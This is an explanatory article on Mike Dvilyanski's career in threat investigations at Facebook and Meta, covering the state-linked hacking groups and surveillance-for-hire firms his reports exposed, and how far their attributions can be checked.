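# Mike Dvilyanski's career in threat investigations at Facebook and Meta

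## Who is Mike Dvilyanski, and what were his jobs at Facebook and Meta?

Mike Dvilyanski is a security investigator who worked under three job titles at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. He investigated hackers who spied on people through the company's platforms, firms that sell such spying, and covert attempts to steer political debate. He is known publicly for signing reports in which the company exposed such groups, the first in December 2020 and the latest known in August 2024, and for talking to the press about some of them. In The Express Tribune's *Facebook says Palestinian spies behind hacking campaign*, a Reuters story from April 2021, he called one group's methods crude but added that "we do see them as persistent."

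Dvilyanski signed all the known reports with colleagues, and the reports use "we" to mean the company's teams. His signature therefore shows that he stood behind a finding, but not who made it.

### What a threat intelligence team does

Threat intelligence is the work of identifying hostile groups, learning how they operate and using that knowledge to stop them. Gleicher and Dvilyanski described Facebook's approach in *Taking Action Against Hackers in Bangladesh and Vietnam*. The company's analysts looked for malware campaigns, influence operations and attempts to hack the platform or individual accounts. When they found a group, they disabled its operation, warned users who needed to protect their accounts, published their findings and worked on the security of the company's products.

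The reports mostly cover two kinds of operation, cyber espionage and influence operations. Meta's *Security*, a page on the company's website, defines cyber espionage as covert efforts to target people in order to collect intelligence or break into their devices and accounts. Much of it depends on social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up information or opening something harmful. Facebook's *Threat Report* (2021) defines influence operations as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". The ones the company removes also hide who is behind them.

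Coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB, is Meta's term for influence operations in which fake accounts are central. The company enforces its rule against CIB based on how accounts behave, not what they post, so a network can break the rule without posting anything false.

A 2021 case helps explain the vocabulary, though it was Ben Nimmo's and not Dvilyanski's. On July 24, a new Facebook account in the name of Wilson Edwards, supposedly a Swiss biologist, claimed that the United States was pressuring World Health Organization scientists studying the origins of COVID-19. Within a week, Chinese state media were running headlines about the claim. On August 10, the Swiss embassy in Beijing said it had no record of such a citizen, and Facebook removed the account the same day. In Meta's *November 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), Nimmo and his team traced the story's early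 spread to several hundred fake accounts. They also found a cluster of real accounts, most belonging to employees of Chinese state infrastructure companies in more than 20 countries, and hardly any engagement from anyone else.

Meta counted 524 Facebook accounts, 20 Pages, four Groups and 86 Instagram accounts in that takedown. This is network disruption, in which the company removes a hostile group's accounts and pages all at once, making it harder for the group to come back.

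Attribution is an evidence-based judgment about who is behind an operation. Nimmo's team linked the biologist to people in mainland China, including employees of the information security firm Sichuan Silence. The team also found that Chinese officials had begun interacting with the story less than an hour after it first appeared, but reported this separately and did not name the Chinese government as the operator. Attribution can take years. Nimmo, Gleicher and colleagues' *Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) tied a network that Facebook had disabled in October 2020 to Iran's state broadcaster. Some reports list networks without attributing them. Franklin, Hundley and colleagues' *Adversarial Threat Report* (2024), which Dvilyanski co-signed, listed a network of 1,326 Facebook accounts aimed at Moldova and Madagascar under "unknown origin".

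Threat indicators are the technical traces of an operation that a company shares so that others can detect it. Gleicher and Dvilyanski ended their post on Bangladesh and Vietnam with eight web domains, two file hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) and two YARA rules (patterns that scanning software can look for in files). *Meta Policy Recommendations for Tackling the Surveillance-for-Hire Industry* (Agranovich and Tikk, 2022) explains the reasoning behind such lists most fully. Agranovich and Tikk hoped that other companies and independent researchers would use the indicators to find the same groups elsewhere on the internet. They also wanted the groups to reconsider their activities because of the consequences of being exposed.

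### Three titles, and two that were not his

Dvilyanski's earliest known byline is on the Bangladesh and Vietnam post, which Meta dates to December 2020 in its list of threat disruptions. He signed it as Cyber Threat Intelligence Manager. By March 2021 he was Head of Cyber Espionage Investigations, the title he used in *Taking Action Against Hackers in China*, written with Gleicher, which exposed a group that had targeted Uyghurs abroad. Facebook does not appear to have said whether this was a promotion or a new name for the same job.

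He kept the second job title for the rest of the year. Israel Hayom's *Facebook disables PA-linked accounts for spying* (2021) used it in April and quoted the company's post on hackers in Palestine, attributing it to him and David Agranovich. The job title appeared again in July in *Taking Action Against Hackers in Iran* (Dvilyanski and Agranovich, 2021), which described another group, and in November in *Taking Action Against Hackers in Pakistan and Syria* (Dvilyanski and Agranovich, 2021), which described four more. In December, *Taking Action Against the Surveillance-For-Hire Industry* (Agranovich and Dvilyanski, 2021) covered companies that spy on people for paying clients.

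Dvilyanski was Head of Threat Investigations by May 2024, according to the report by Franklin, Hundley and colleagues. He had the same title that August, when Franklin, Torrey and colleagues (2024) published the next quarter's findings in *Adversarial Threat Report*.

So his title changed at some point between December 2021 and May 2024. Several documents from that period don't help narrow down the date. Other people signed the quarterly reports of April 2022 and November 2023, and the posts announcing the reports of August 2022 and February 2023. Nobody signed the November 2022 report.

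His new title no longer includes cyber espionage. Both 2024 reports mainly cover influence operations, with six newly discovered networks in each and an update on Doppelganger, a persistent Russian campaign known for imitating the websites of real news outlets. His remit seems to have widened, but this is inferred from his title and the two reports' tables of contents. Meta does not appear to have published a description of the job.

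Nimmo was "Global Threat Intelligence Lead" and Agranovich was "Director, Threat Disruption". Both titles are easy to attribute to Dvilyanski by mistake, but no known source gives him either one. Nimmo's title is understandably confused with "Cyber Threat Intelligence Manager" because the two sound similar and Nimmo's became vaguer over time. In November 2021 Nimmo was Global IO Threat Intelligence Lead, where IO stands for influence operations, and in April 2022 his byline spelled out "for Influence Operations". By August, when Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) announced the second quarterly report in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Second Quarter 2022*, the qualifier was gone, and a reader could easily have taken Nimmo for the head of all threat intelligence at the company.

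### Gleicher, Agranovich and Nimmo

Nathaniel Gleicher was Facebook's Head of Security Policy. According to the biography that the U.S. Congress (2020) posted in June 2020, he brought the company's security, policy and legal teams together to counter election interference and information operations. He is a computer scientist and lawyer who had earlier prosecuted cybercrime at the Department of Justice and directed cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council. He has since become global head of both security policy and counter-fraud, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's speaker profile, *Nathaniel Gleicher*.

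Agranovich's job combined investigation and policy. Before Meta, he was Director for Intelligence at the National Security Council, where he led the US government's work against foreign interference in elections, according to Warsaw Security Forum's *David Agranovich*. In a paper that illustrates the policy side of his job, he and Eneken Tikk asked governments to put spyware under export controls and vendors to check who their customers were. By 2024 his title had become Security Policy Director, Threat Disruption.

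Nimmo specialized in influence operations. Carnegie Endowment's *Ben Nimmo* lists his earlier roles: he had co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and then served as the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks. The date he left Meta is less clear. He signed the November 2023 report but not the May 2024 one, and the undated Carnegie profile still lists him at Meta.

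Dvilyanski appears to have no comparable published biography, whether from his employer, an event organizer, or himself. What he did before December 2020 is therefore unknown, including when he joined Facebook.

The combined report of December 1, 2021 is the only known report credited to both Nimmo and Dvilyanski. Gleicher (2021) announced it under his own name alone in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, but the full report apparently had four authors. DISARM Foundation's *Incident I00082*, an entry in a public catalogue of the techniques that influence operations use, credits it to Gleicher, Nimmo, Agranovich and Dvilyanski. This is a third party's record, not Meta's own title page, but a cataloguer would have had little reason to invent the names.

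Similarly, the announcement of the spyware report had two authors, but Israel Defense's *Big tech targets cyber surveillance industry* lists Gleicher as a third for the full report.

| Date | Subject | Who signed with Dvilyanski | His title | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Hackers in Bangladesh and Vietnam | Gleicher | Cyber Threat Intelligence Manager | Gleicher and Dvilyanski |
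| March 2021 | Hackers in China | Gleicher | Head of Cyber Espionage Investigations | Dvilyanski and Gleicher |
| April 2021 | Hackers in Palestine | Agranovich | Head of Cyber Espionage Investigations | Israel Hayom |
| July 2021 | Hackers in Iran | Agranovich | Head of Cyber Espionage Investigations | Dvilyanski and Agranovich |
| November 2021 | Hackers in Pakistan and Syria | Agranovich | Head of Cyber Espionage Investigations | Dvilyanski and Agranovich |
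| December 2021 | Combined report on CIB and mass harassment | Gleicher, Nimmo, Agranovich | No title in the catalogue | DISARM Foundation |
| December 2021 | Surveillance-for-hire (full report) | Agranovich, Gleicher | Head of Cyber Espionage Investigations | Israel Defense |
| May 2024 | First quarter of 2024 | Franklin, Hundley, Torrey, Agranovich | Head of Threat Investigations | Franklin and colleagues |
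| August 2024 | Second quarter of 2024 | Franklin, Torrey, Agranovich | Head of Threat Investigations | Franklin and colleagues |

The newer names in the 2024 rows are Margarita Franklin, who ran public affairs for security; Lindsay Hundley, who led policy on influence operations; and Mike Torrey, a security engineer.

### From single cases to twice-yearly reports

The table has a long gap in the middle, at least partly because Meta changed how it publishes its findings. Facebook began in September 2017 with a post about a Russian influence operation. For the next two and a half years it wrote a post for each removal or batch of removals, and in March 2020 it added monthly roundups of coordinated inauthentic behavior. Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) counted more than 150 influence operations since 2017, including 52 networks removed in 2021.

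Meta published separate posts about hackers. Its list has five with titles that begin "Taking Action Against Hackers in", the first from December 2020 and the last from November 2021, and Dvilyanski's name is on all five.

The combined report replaced it. Gleicher justified the first one, in December 2021, by arguing that hostile networks do not try to fit neatly into one of the company's policies. That report covered CIB, brigading (ganging up to harass someone into silence) and mass reporting (filing false complaints to get an account taken down). Four months later, Nimmo, Agranovich and Gleicher (2022) added cyber espionage in *Adversarial Threat Report* and tried out a quarterly schedule. One of their cases shows why sorting networks by policy had become awkward. Azerbaijan's interior ministry had run a network that broke into the accounts of activists and journalists and then posted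 as the owners, which is both espionage and CIB.

That April 2022 report opened with three cyber espionage networks, which were Dvilyanski's subject, but he was not listed as an author. So the absence of his name from a byline is weak evidence of what he was working on.

The last quarterly report covered the first quarter of 2025. In December 2025, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) introduced a twice-yearly schedule and new sections on fraud and on threats that involve AI. The latest edition, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), came out in August 2026. It has chapters on AI security, fraud and scams, CIB, terrorist organizations and surveillance-for-hire, but none devoted to state-linked hackers like those described in Dvilyanski's five posts.

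Neither of these two reports has named authors, and the title page of the February 2025 report, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), has none either. The missing names don't show whether Dvilyanski had left or stayed, since Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), from November of that year, was also unsigned, and he was still signing reports in 2024. He has made no known public statement since August 2024, and his current job is unknown.

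## What did the cyber espionage investigations find?

The five posts credited to Dvilyanski and a colleague between December 2020 and November 2021 exposed ten groups of hackers. Nine of them used false identities or disguised links to deceive people, and hosted their malware on websites and app stores outside Facebook. Dvilyanski and Agranovich described this method in most detail in their July 2021 post about an Iranian group called Tortoiseshell.

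### Tortoiseshell's fake recruiters

Tortoiseshell had been active since 2018, mainly against companies in the Middle East, according to The Record's *Facebook disrupts Iranian group targeting US defense and aerospace sectors*. Facebook found it pursuing military personnel and employees of defense and aerospace companies, mostly in the United States but also in Britain and the rest of Europe. In AFP's *Facebook says Iran-based spies targeted defense workers* (2021), Dvilyanski dated this shift to 2020. But Cisco's researchers had already reported in September 2019 that the group had set up a fake job site for US military veterans, according to The Iran Primer's *Iranian Hackers Targeted Western Militaries*.

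The hackers first created fake personas, each with profiles on several social networks to look more believable. Many claimed to be recruiters or employees at defense and aerospace companies in the target's own country. Others claimed to work in hospitality, medicine, journalism, airlines or NGOs. In some cases the hackers talked to a target for months.

They then moved the conversation to email, a messaging service or a collaboration service. Facebook scans links and files for malware, and The Record said the move was a way to avoid those scans.

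The supposed recruiter could then send the target to a website. Some sites imitated recruiting pages for particular defense companies, and one imitated a US Department of Labor job search site. Facebook's investigators thought the hackers used their sites to steal passwords for work and personal accounts, and to record which devices, networks and software a person used so that they could send malware tailored to that person's computer.

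The malware could log keystrokes and give the hackers remote control of a machine. One version came inside an Excel spreadsheet, gathered information about the computer, and wrote it into a hidden part of the spreadsheet. So the hackers presumably had to persuade the target to save the file and send it back, which would be a natural request from a recruiter.

Dvilyanski told reporters, "It is hard for us to know how successful this campaign was." He said the company had removed fewer than 200 accounts and notified fewer than 200 people. AFP described those people as users who may have fallen for the ruse, but The Record and Facebook's own post described them as people the group had targeted. Those notified were therefore probably people the hackers had approached, whether or not they were hacked.

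### How Facebook responded

Facebook took down the group's accounts, stopped users from sharing links to the group's web domains, warned the people it believed the group had targeted, and shared its findings with other technology companies. It also informed law enforcement, according to AFP.

These steps had limited effect because most of the operation took place outside Facebook. Removing a fake recruiter's Facebook account did not end a conversation that had already moved to email, and blocking a link on Facebook did not take the website offline. "We were only part of this campaign," Dvilyanski said. Other companies also had to act. According to Al-Monitor, LinkedIn said it had deleted a number of fictitious accounts, and Twitter said it was investigating.

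Facebook's *Taking Action Against Hackers in Palestine* (2021) provides the clearest example of information sharing that worked. A group called Arid Viper had hidden iPhone spyware inside a working chat app and distributed it through a Chinese app development site. Facebook told its industry partners, and the group lost several of the developer certificates it needed to install the app on people's phones. Arid Viper then tried to build its own means of distribution. Dvilyanski and Gleicher had reported a similar effect in March 2021, writing that a Chinese group's activity had slowed at various times, probably because Facebook and other companies had acted against it.

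### Targets and methods in the other cases

| Post | Group | Main targets | Whom Facebook or Meta linked it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | APT32, Vietnam | Vietnamese rights activists, foreign governments, news agencies, businesses | CyberOne Group, an IT company |
| December 2020 | Unnamed group, Bangladesh | Activists, journalists, religious minorities | Two nonprofit organizations |
| March 2021 | Evil Eye, China | Uyghur activists, journalists and dissidents, mostly abroad | No operator named; two companies made some of its tools |
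| April 2021 | Unnamed network, West Bank | Journalists, government critics, activists, Syrian and Iraqi military groups | The Palestinian Authority's Preventive Security Service |
| April 2021 | Arid Viper, Palestinian territories | Officials, members of the Fatah party, student groups, security forces | No operator named |
| July 2021 | Tortoiseshell, Iran | Military personnel, defense and aerospace workers | No operator named; a Tehran company made part of its malware |
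| November 2021 | SideCopy, Pakistan | People tied to the former Afghan government, army and police | No operator named |
| November 2021 | Syrian Electronic Army | Aid organizations, journalists, activists, government critics | Syria's Air Force Intelligence |
| November 2021 | APT-C-37, Syria | The Free Syrian Army and soldiers who had joined the opposition | Probably a separate unit of Air Force Intelligence |
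| November 2021 | Unnamed group, Syria | Minorities, Kurdish journalists, the White Helmets rescue organization | Individuals associated with the Syrian government |

Six of the ten groups had activists or journalists among their targets. Tortoiseshell's interest in defense companies was not typical, though it is closer to what most people imagine as espionage.

The false identities varied with the target. Evil Eye's hackers posed as journalists, students, human rights advocates and fellow Uyghurs. APT32 invented activists and businesses, and sometimes made romantic approaches. It also created matching profiles and fake organizations on other websites, so that suspicious people who looked them up would find something. SideCopy mostly posed as young women.

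The groups used apps as bait. Evil Eye put malware into a Uyghur keyboard, a prayer app and a dictionary, and offered them in imitation app stores. SideCopy offered chat apps, some of which worked. The West Bank network built an app that supposedly let journalists submit articles about human rights, but its only real function was to install malware.

Evil Eye and APT32 also used watering hole attacks, in which hackers infect websites that their targets already visit, so they don't need to talk to the targets. Evil Eye sent its iPhone malware only to visitors who passed checks on details such as their browser, country and language settings, which made the malware harder for others to discover.

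At the other extreme, the unnamed Syrian group relied on malware that anyone could buy. Antivirus software could already detect much of it, which probably made the group less effective. But Dvilyanski and Agranovich suggested in November 2021 that common tools may have helped it "hide in the noise", since no security company had been tracking it as a separate group.

SideCopy became more active between April and August 2021, as the Afghan government was collapsing, and the company hurried to finish its investigation and added protections for Afghan users. Dvilyanski told the Associated Press that the West Bank network had intensified its work in the six months before April 2021. The AP's story in the Daily Journal noted that Palestinian elections were approaching. He told Reuters that the network had used about 300 fake or hacked accounts to target about 800 people, according to Jordan News.

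The text of the April post names no authors. JNS's *Facebook disables PA-linked accounts ‘used for spying’* and an Israel Hayom article both credit it to Dvilyanski and Agranovich, but their headlines are so similar that one article may be a copy of the other. The credit is probably right, since Dvilyanski also presented the findings to two news agencies.

The Bangladeshi case was an exception to the usual method, and Gleicher and Dvilyanski described no malware in it. They linked it to two nonprofits, Don's Team and the Crime Research and Analysis Foundation. The two organizations worked together to falsely report people to Facebook for offenses including impersonation, nudity and terrorism, hoping to get their accounts removed. They also hacked accounts and Pages, probably by breaking into email and devices and by abusing Facebook's account recovery process. At least once, they took over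 a Page by hacking one administrator's account and removing the other administrators, and then disabled the Page. Facebook removed the organizations' accounts and Pages and informed other companies.

### "Linked to a company" and "ordered by a state"

Different people may write an operation's malware, run its fake accounts and choose its targets. Evidence of who did one of these tasks does not show who did the others, and the posts usually presented evidence about only one or two.

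In the Iranian case, Facebook's analysts concluded that Mahak Rayan Afraz (MRA), an IT company in Tehran, had developed part of Tortoiseshell's malware. They added that MRA had ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and that some of its current and former executives had links to companies under US sanctions. This makes a state connection plausible, but Agranovich told reporters that the company had no solid evidence linking the hackers to an Iranian government entity. Dvilyanski said that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly traced the malware to "a vendor or front company with ties to IRGC" before. He did not specify whether MRA sold to the Guard or was a cover for it.

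Persian Heritage's *Iranian Hackers Target US Military, Defense Companies* reported that Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, agreed with Facebook's assessment that Iran, and the Guard in particular, was behind the campaign. Facebook had not gone that far, and Mandiant, as quoted by FDD (2021), said only that it could tie the activity "to a company we believe is associated with the IRGC".

In the Chinese case, Dvilyanski and Gleicher named two companies, Beijing Best United Technology and Dalian 9Rush Technology, as developers of some of Evil Eye's Android malware. They also wrote that another group, PoisonCarp, used some of the same vendors' malware. Some security companies treated PoisonCarp and Evil Eye as one group, but Facebook's analysis of activity on its own platform suggested that they were separate. If so, at least two groups had the same suppliers, and finding a supplier's code on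 a phone would not show which group had put it there.

Gleicher and Dvilyanski linked APT32's activity, and not just some of its tools, to CyberOne, which is a more serious accusation. But they did not explain whether CyberOne employed the hackers, managed them or helped them in some other way, and they did not accuse the Vietnamese government. Amnesty International's *Click and Bait* (2021) reports that FireEye, another cybersecurity company, had described the group's operations as "aligned with Vietnamese state interests". FireEye based this judgment on whom the group attacked, which is weaker evidence of state control than proof that the group took government orders.

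The Alliance for Securing Democracy reasonably took the words "well-resourced and persistent" in the Evil Eye post as a hint that a state was involved. The company used nearly the same phrase in its posts about APT32, Tortoiseshell and SideCopy, and it did not name a government operator in any of the four cases. The phrase may have been a way to signal suspicion without making an accusation, but it gives outsiders nothing to check.

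The company accused state bodies when it thought it could. It linked the West Bank network to the Preventive Security Service and two of the Syrian groups to Air Force Intelligence. It connected the third Syrian group only to individuals associated with the government.

### What outsiders could check

For most of the groups, the company published threat indicators, which are good evidence that an operation existed and can connect it to earlier ones. The list for Tortoiseshell had more than 180 web domains, including one that matches the name of the fake veterans' site from 2019, so an outsider could confirm part of Facebook's identification of the group. Sarah Jones, an analyst at Mandiant, evidently looked at the domains, since she thought it noteworthy that some used Donald Trump's name.

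Indicators are much less useful for checking who was responsible. The Tortoiseshell post had no file fingerprints, so readers could not use it to find the malware that MRA had supposedly written or compare that malware with the firm's other work. The Evil Eye post included fingerprints for eight malicious apps but did not explain how Facebook linked them to the two Chinese companies. FireEye's research had helped make the link to one of the companies, which is some reassurance. Facebook published no indicators in the Bangladeshi case, so readers had to rely on its word for all its findings.

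The company relied on data that only it could see. When the Associated Press asked how Facebook had identified the Preventive Security Service, Dvilyanski cited "technical signals and infrastructure" and "high confidence" but declined to elaborate. He told Reuters that there were multiple data points. An investigator may have good reasons for not saying more, since the details would show the hackers what to change, but outsiders are left with little to weigh against a denial. The service's spokesman, Ikrimah Thabet, rejected the accusations and said that the service worked within the law and respected privacy.

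Two outside commentators responded differently to Facebook's announcement, and neither is reported to have offered technical evidence of his own. Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch accepted Facebook's account and condemned the hacking as an attempt to silence critics. Ron Moritz, a cybersecurity expert at an Israeli investment firm, called the announcement "good storytelling" that made Facebook look as if it was policing the internet, though he thought the tactics made sense before an election.

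CyberOne also denied the accusation, telling Reuters that it was not OceanLotus, another name for APT32. The Hacker News (2020) reported the denial and said the company's website appeared to be offline. An archived copy showed that CyberOne had been hiring malware analysts and people to test computer defenses by attacking them. Those are normal jobs at a security company, so the advertisements are weak evidence for or against the accusation.

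Outsiders had confirmed APT32's methods, but they could not confirm the group's link to CyberOne from the evidence Facebook published. In November 2020, a month before Facebook's post, the security company Volexity had warned that the group was using Facebook pages to spread malware, according to CyberScoop.

Researchers had previously found one of SideCopy's malware families in attacks on Indian military forces, according to Vumetric's *Facebook Bans Pakistani and Syrian Hacker Groups for Abusing its Platform* (2021). That fits with SideCopy being a Pakistani group but does not identify who ran it.

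### Later evidence about Mahak Rayan Afraz

After Facebook accused MRA in 2021, Reuters could not immediately find contact details for the firm, and neither its former employees nor Iran's mission to the United Nations immediately replied to questions, according to Israel Hayom's *Iranian hackers used Facebook to spy on US military personnel* (2021). Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, had already described MRA in 2020 as a contractor for Iran's cyber program. Agranovich said Facebook's post was new in linking the firm to a specific group of hackers.

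The US government later supported that link. In April 2024, it sanctioned Mehrsam Andisheh Saz Nik, which it identified as MRA under a new name. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Designates Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting U.S. Companies and Government Agencies* (2024) called it a front company for the Guard's cyber command and associated it with several hacking groups, including Tortoiseshell. Recorded Future (2024) had reported in January that Iranian contractors such as MRA periodically close and rebrand, probably because of US indictments.

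The Treasury also accused a former MRA employee, Reza Kazemifar, of helping to test malware aimed at job seekers, especially military veterans. The fake job site that Cisco's researchers found in 2019 had a very similar purpose.

On the same day, prosecutors unsealed charges against Kazemifar and three other Iranians over a hacking campaign that ran from about 2016 to April 2021. Three of the four had worked at MRA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges Four Iranian Nationals for Multi-Year Cyber Campaign*, and prosecutors called the firm a front for the hackers' operations. They alleged Kazemifar had also worked for an electronic warfare unit of the Guard from about 2014 to 2020. If so, the firm and the Guard shared at least one employee, the kind of direct connection between them that Facebook had not identified in 2021.

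An earlier indictment of one of the four, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Alireza Shafie Nasab*, alleges that hackers used the familiar methods of posing as women on social media and sending targets malicious links or documents. An employee of a defense contractor allegedly clicked on a link, and the hackers broke into that person's work account shortly afterward.

No court had tested the charges when the department announced them, because all four defendants were at large. Prosecutors did not mention Tortoiseshell, and the Treasury listed the campaign they described separately from the firm's association with that group. The charges therefore support the claim that MRA worked with the Guard, but don't directly support the claim that it wrote Tortoiseshell's malware. The Treasury's statement is the best official support for the malware claim, but the Treasury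 did not explain its evidence and may have drawn on Facebook's own report. Dvilyanski had left open whether MRA was a vendor or a front company, but both departments concluded that it was a front.

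## What did the investigation of surveillance-for-hire firms show?

Surveillance-for-hire firms, which Meta also calls cyber mercenaries, sell spying services to many clients, some of them private, whereas Mahak Rayan Afraz appears to have worked for one government. On December 16, 2021, Meta announced that it had banned seven surveillance-for-hire entities, which had targeted people in more than 100 countries. Dvilyanski signed both the announcement and the full report.

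### From a public profile to a hacked phone

In *Informe de Amenazas en la industria de servicios de vigilancia por contratación*, the Spanish edition of the full report, Dvilyanski, Agranovich and Gleicher (2021) divided the firms' work into reconnaissance, engagement and exploitation, a sequence they called the surveillance chain.

In the reconnaissance phase, software collects whatever it can find about the activist on blogs, social media, news sites and forums. Someone also uses a fake account to look through her friends and reactions, and perhaps to join her groups. Either the firm or its client runs this account, the client using the firm's software. She probably notices nothing.

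Engagement begins when the operator contacts the target or a person close to her. The operator now knows enough to invent an identity she will find believable, such as a television producer interested in her cause, and creates traces of the producer on other websites in case she checks. The operator may only want her to reveal something in conversation, but often wants her to open a link or a file.

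That link starts the exploitation phase. It may lead to a fake login page that steals her password, or infect her phone with malware. Depending on the malware, the client can then read her messages, look at her photos, follow her location and switch on her microphone.

Public debate had focused on this last phase. Agranovich and Dvilyanski wanted to intervene sooner because the earlier phases make the last one possible, and stopping the fake producer would protect the activist before anyone got into her phone. Meta can also do the most in the early phases, since it can see fake profiles on its own platforms but usually can't see what happens on a hacked phone. The strategy works less well against firms that sell zero-click attacks, which infect a device without any action by its owner, because these firms may not need to engage the target at all.

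### The seven entities

| Entity and base | Phases | Accounts removed (approximate) | Examples of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobwebs Technologies, Israel | Reconnaissance, engagement | 200 | Activists, opposition politicians and officials in Hong Kong and Mexico |
| Cognyte, Israel | Reconnaissance, engagement | 100 | Journalists and politicians around the world |
| Black Cube, Israel | All three | 300 | Palestinian activists; people in mining, energy and medicine |
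| Bluehawk CI, Israel | All three | 100 | Opponents of the government of Ras al-Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates |
| BellTroX, India | All three | 400 | Lawyers, doctors, activists and clergy |
| Cytrox, North Macedonia | Mainly exploitation | 300 | Politicians and journalists, including in Egypt and Armenia |
| Unknown entity, China | Mainly reconnaissance and exploitation | 100 | Minority groups in Xinjiang, Myanmar and Hong Kong |

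The counts add up to about 1,500 accounts, but they do not reliably show how active each firm was. BellTroX had the most accounts, but the great majority had been dormant for years. It was sporadically active on Facebook between 2013 and 2019 and then stopped, until a small number of accounts using the same methods appeared in 2021.

Meta alerted about 50,000 people. As in the Tortoiseshell case, these were possible targets, not necessarily victims.

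The Daily Beast identified some fake accounts that posed as journalists from Fox News and Italy's La Stampa and asked people for on-camera interviews. This helped Meta find the rest of the operation and the firm behind it, Bluehawk.

In the Chinese case, Meta's analysts studied the servers that controlled the malware and concluded that law enforcement in China had used it. They found that some copies had been installed alongside facial recognition software from a Beijing company, and that customers needed a physical security key to log in to that system. Although the analysts could not identify the malware's developers, they could tell that the developers worked Monday to Friday and did most of their programming on Mondays.

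### Two reports on Cytrox

Cytrox makes Predator, spyware for iPhones and Android phones. On the day Meta published its findings, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published its own in *Pegasus vs. Predator* (2021). It had found Predator on the phones of two Egyptians, the exiled politician Ayman Nour and the host of a popular news program who asked to remain anonymous. Nour's phone was also infected with Pegasus, the better-known spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group. Citizen Lab concluded that two different governments were operating the two programs.

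*Facebook’s parent cracks down on companies that spied on users* (Gallagher, 2021) reports that Nour had become suspicious because his phone was overheating. Both men had received WhatsApp messages with links to what looked like news websites.

Citizen Lab examined phones and searched the internet for servers that delivered Predator, while Meta could see about 300 Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to Cytrox. Meta also published more than 300 web domains that it believed Cytrox had used, the only threat indicators in its report. Many of them imitate Greek news sites or Egyptian businesses, which fits with Cytrox having customers in both countries. Dvilyanski and colleagues wrote that the sites infected only visitors who passed checks on details such as their IP address and type of device, and could send others to a real news site.

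Both teams listed Egypt, Armenia, Greece, Saudi Arabia and Oman as having Cytrox customers. Gallagher reported that only Citizen Lab listed Indonesia, Madagascar and Serbia. Meta added Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Vietnam, the Philippines and Germany. Citizen Lab's director described Meta's additions as government clients, but Meta had described them only as clients.

The two teams' agreement on five countries is good evidence, but it would be stronger if they had worked separately. Citizen Lab prompted Meta's investigation by sharing its findings, and the two worked together to obtain copies of the malware.

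### Was the targeting "indiscriminate"?

Meta's investigators concluded that surveillance firms' targeting was indiscriminate, although the firms often say that their products are meant only for use against criminals and terrorists. In DW's *Facebook warns 50,000 were targets of spyware* (2021), Gleicher said it looked like "indiscriminate targeting on behalf of the highest bidder."

In the report, "indiscriminate" means that the firms would work for any client, whoever that client wanted to spy on. The firms did not choose people at random. Black Cube tailored its fake identities to each target, and Cytrox took care to infect only the right people.

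They had good evidence for the narrower claim that the firms did not target only criminals and terrorists. Black Cube's clients included law firms, businesses and private individuals, which have no role in fighting terrorism. BellTroX had targeted doctors and members of the clergy. Citizen Lab's examination of Nour's phone supports the claim with evidence from outside Meta.

The evidence for the broader claim is weaker. Dvilyanski and his co-authors did not know which clients, if any, the firms had turned away. They also did not say how many of the 50,000 people were journalists or activists and how many were suspects in police investigations, though they acknowledged that some activity by Cobwebs's customers was related to law enforcement.

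Most of the accused firms did not respond to requests for comment, Gallagher reported. Black Cube said that it complied with local laws, helped leading law firms prove bribery and "does not undertake any phishing or hacking". It did not address the accusation that it used fake identities, which was the most detailed part of Meta's case. Its denial of hacking is somewhat credible, because although Meta listed Black Cube under all three phases, including exploitation, the report describes no actual hacking by the firm, only attempts to get people's personal email addresses, possibly for later phishing.

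Cobwebs also said that it obeyed the law and that Meta had not contacted it. Meta said it had sent cease-and-desist warnings to all seven entities. The warning to Cobwebs may not have arrived by then.

Agranovich and Dvilyanski acknowledged that a platform has "no scalable way to discern the purpose or legitimacy of such targeting." Meta may see a fake account collecting information about someone, but the surveillance firm hides who its client is and how they will use the information. A detective could use the same software to find a kidnapper that an official uses to track down a critic. Meta therefore banned the behavior regardless of who was behind it or whom it targeted.

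This is a reasonable rule, but it hinders legitimate investigators. The report says police can send Meta a lawful request for information instead. But such requests can only produce data that Meta holds, which is much less than spyware can take from a phone. The concession also makes "indiscriminate" harder to defend, because if Meta could not judge the purpose of most of the surveillance it found, it could not know how much of it was abusive.

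### Proposals for governments and the industry

Dvilyanski and his co-authors called for international oversight of the industry, with "know your customer" standards that would require firms to check who was buying from them. This would make sellers responsible for judging their clients, since they at least know who their clients are. They also wanted technology companies to investigate abuses together and share their findings, because each company sees only part of an operation, and to take legal action where they could. They welcomed new laws and export controls, and called for a public debate about when police and private companies should be allowed to use such tools.

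Even with customer checks, an approved client can still misuse what it buys. NSO has said that it sells only to government agencies, cannot see how they use Pegasus, and ends contracts when it finds wrongdoing. The Record's *Spyware and surveillance-for-hire industry ‘growing globally’* pointed out that NSO has never explained how it can find wrongdoing if it cannot see how clients use the software.

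In a December 2022 paper, Agranovich and Tikk proposed several measures that would apply after a sale. Firms would have to notify the people under surveillance and disclose who their customers were and how those customers used the tools. Targets would be able to seek legal redress. Governments would publish limits on their own use of spyware and regularly disclose what they bought. The paper went further than the 2021 report by suggesting that governments could ban sales of surveillance software altogether. Notifying targets would probably be the hardest to put into practice, because a warning could ruin a legitimate investigation.

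### Later reports, and the firms that came back

Meta's *Threat Report on the Surveillance-for-Hire Industry*, from December 2022, lists Dvilyanski among its authors, so he was still publishing findings on commercial spyware a year after the first report. He did not sign the policy paper released with it. News coverage of the February 2024 report does not name its authors, and the August 2026 report is unsigned.

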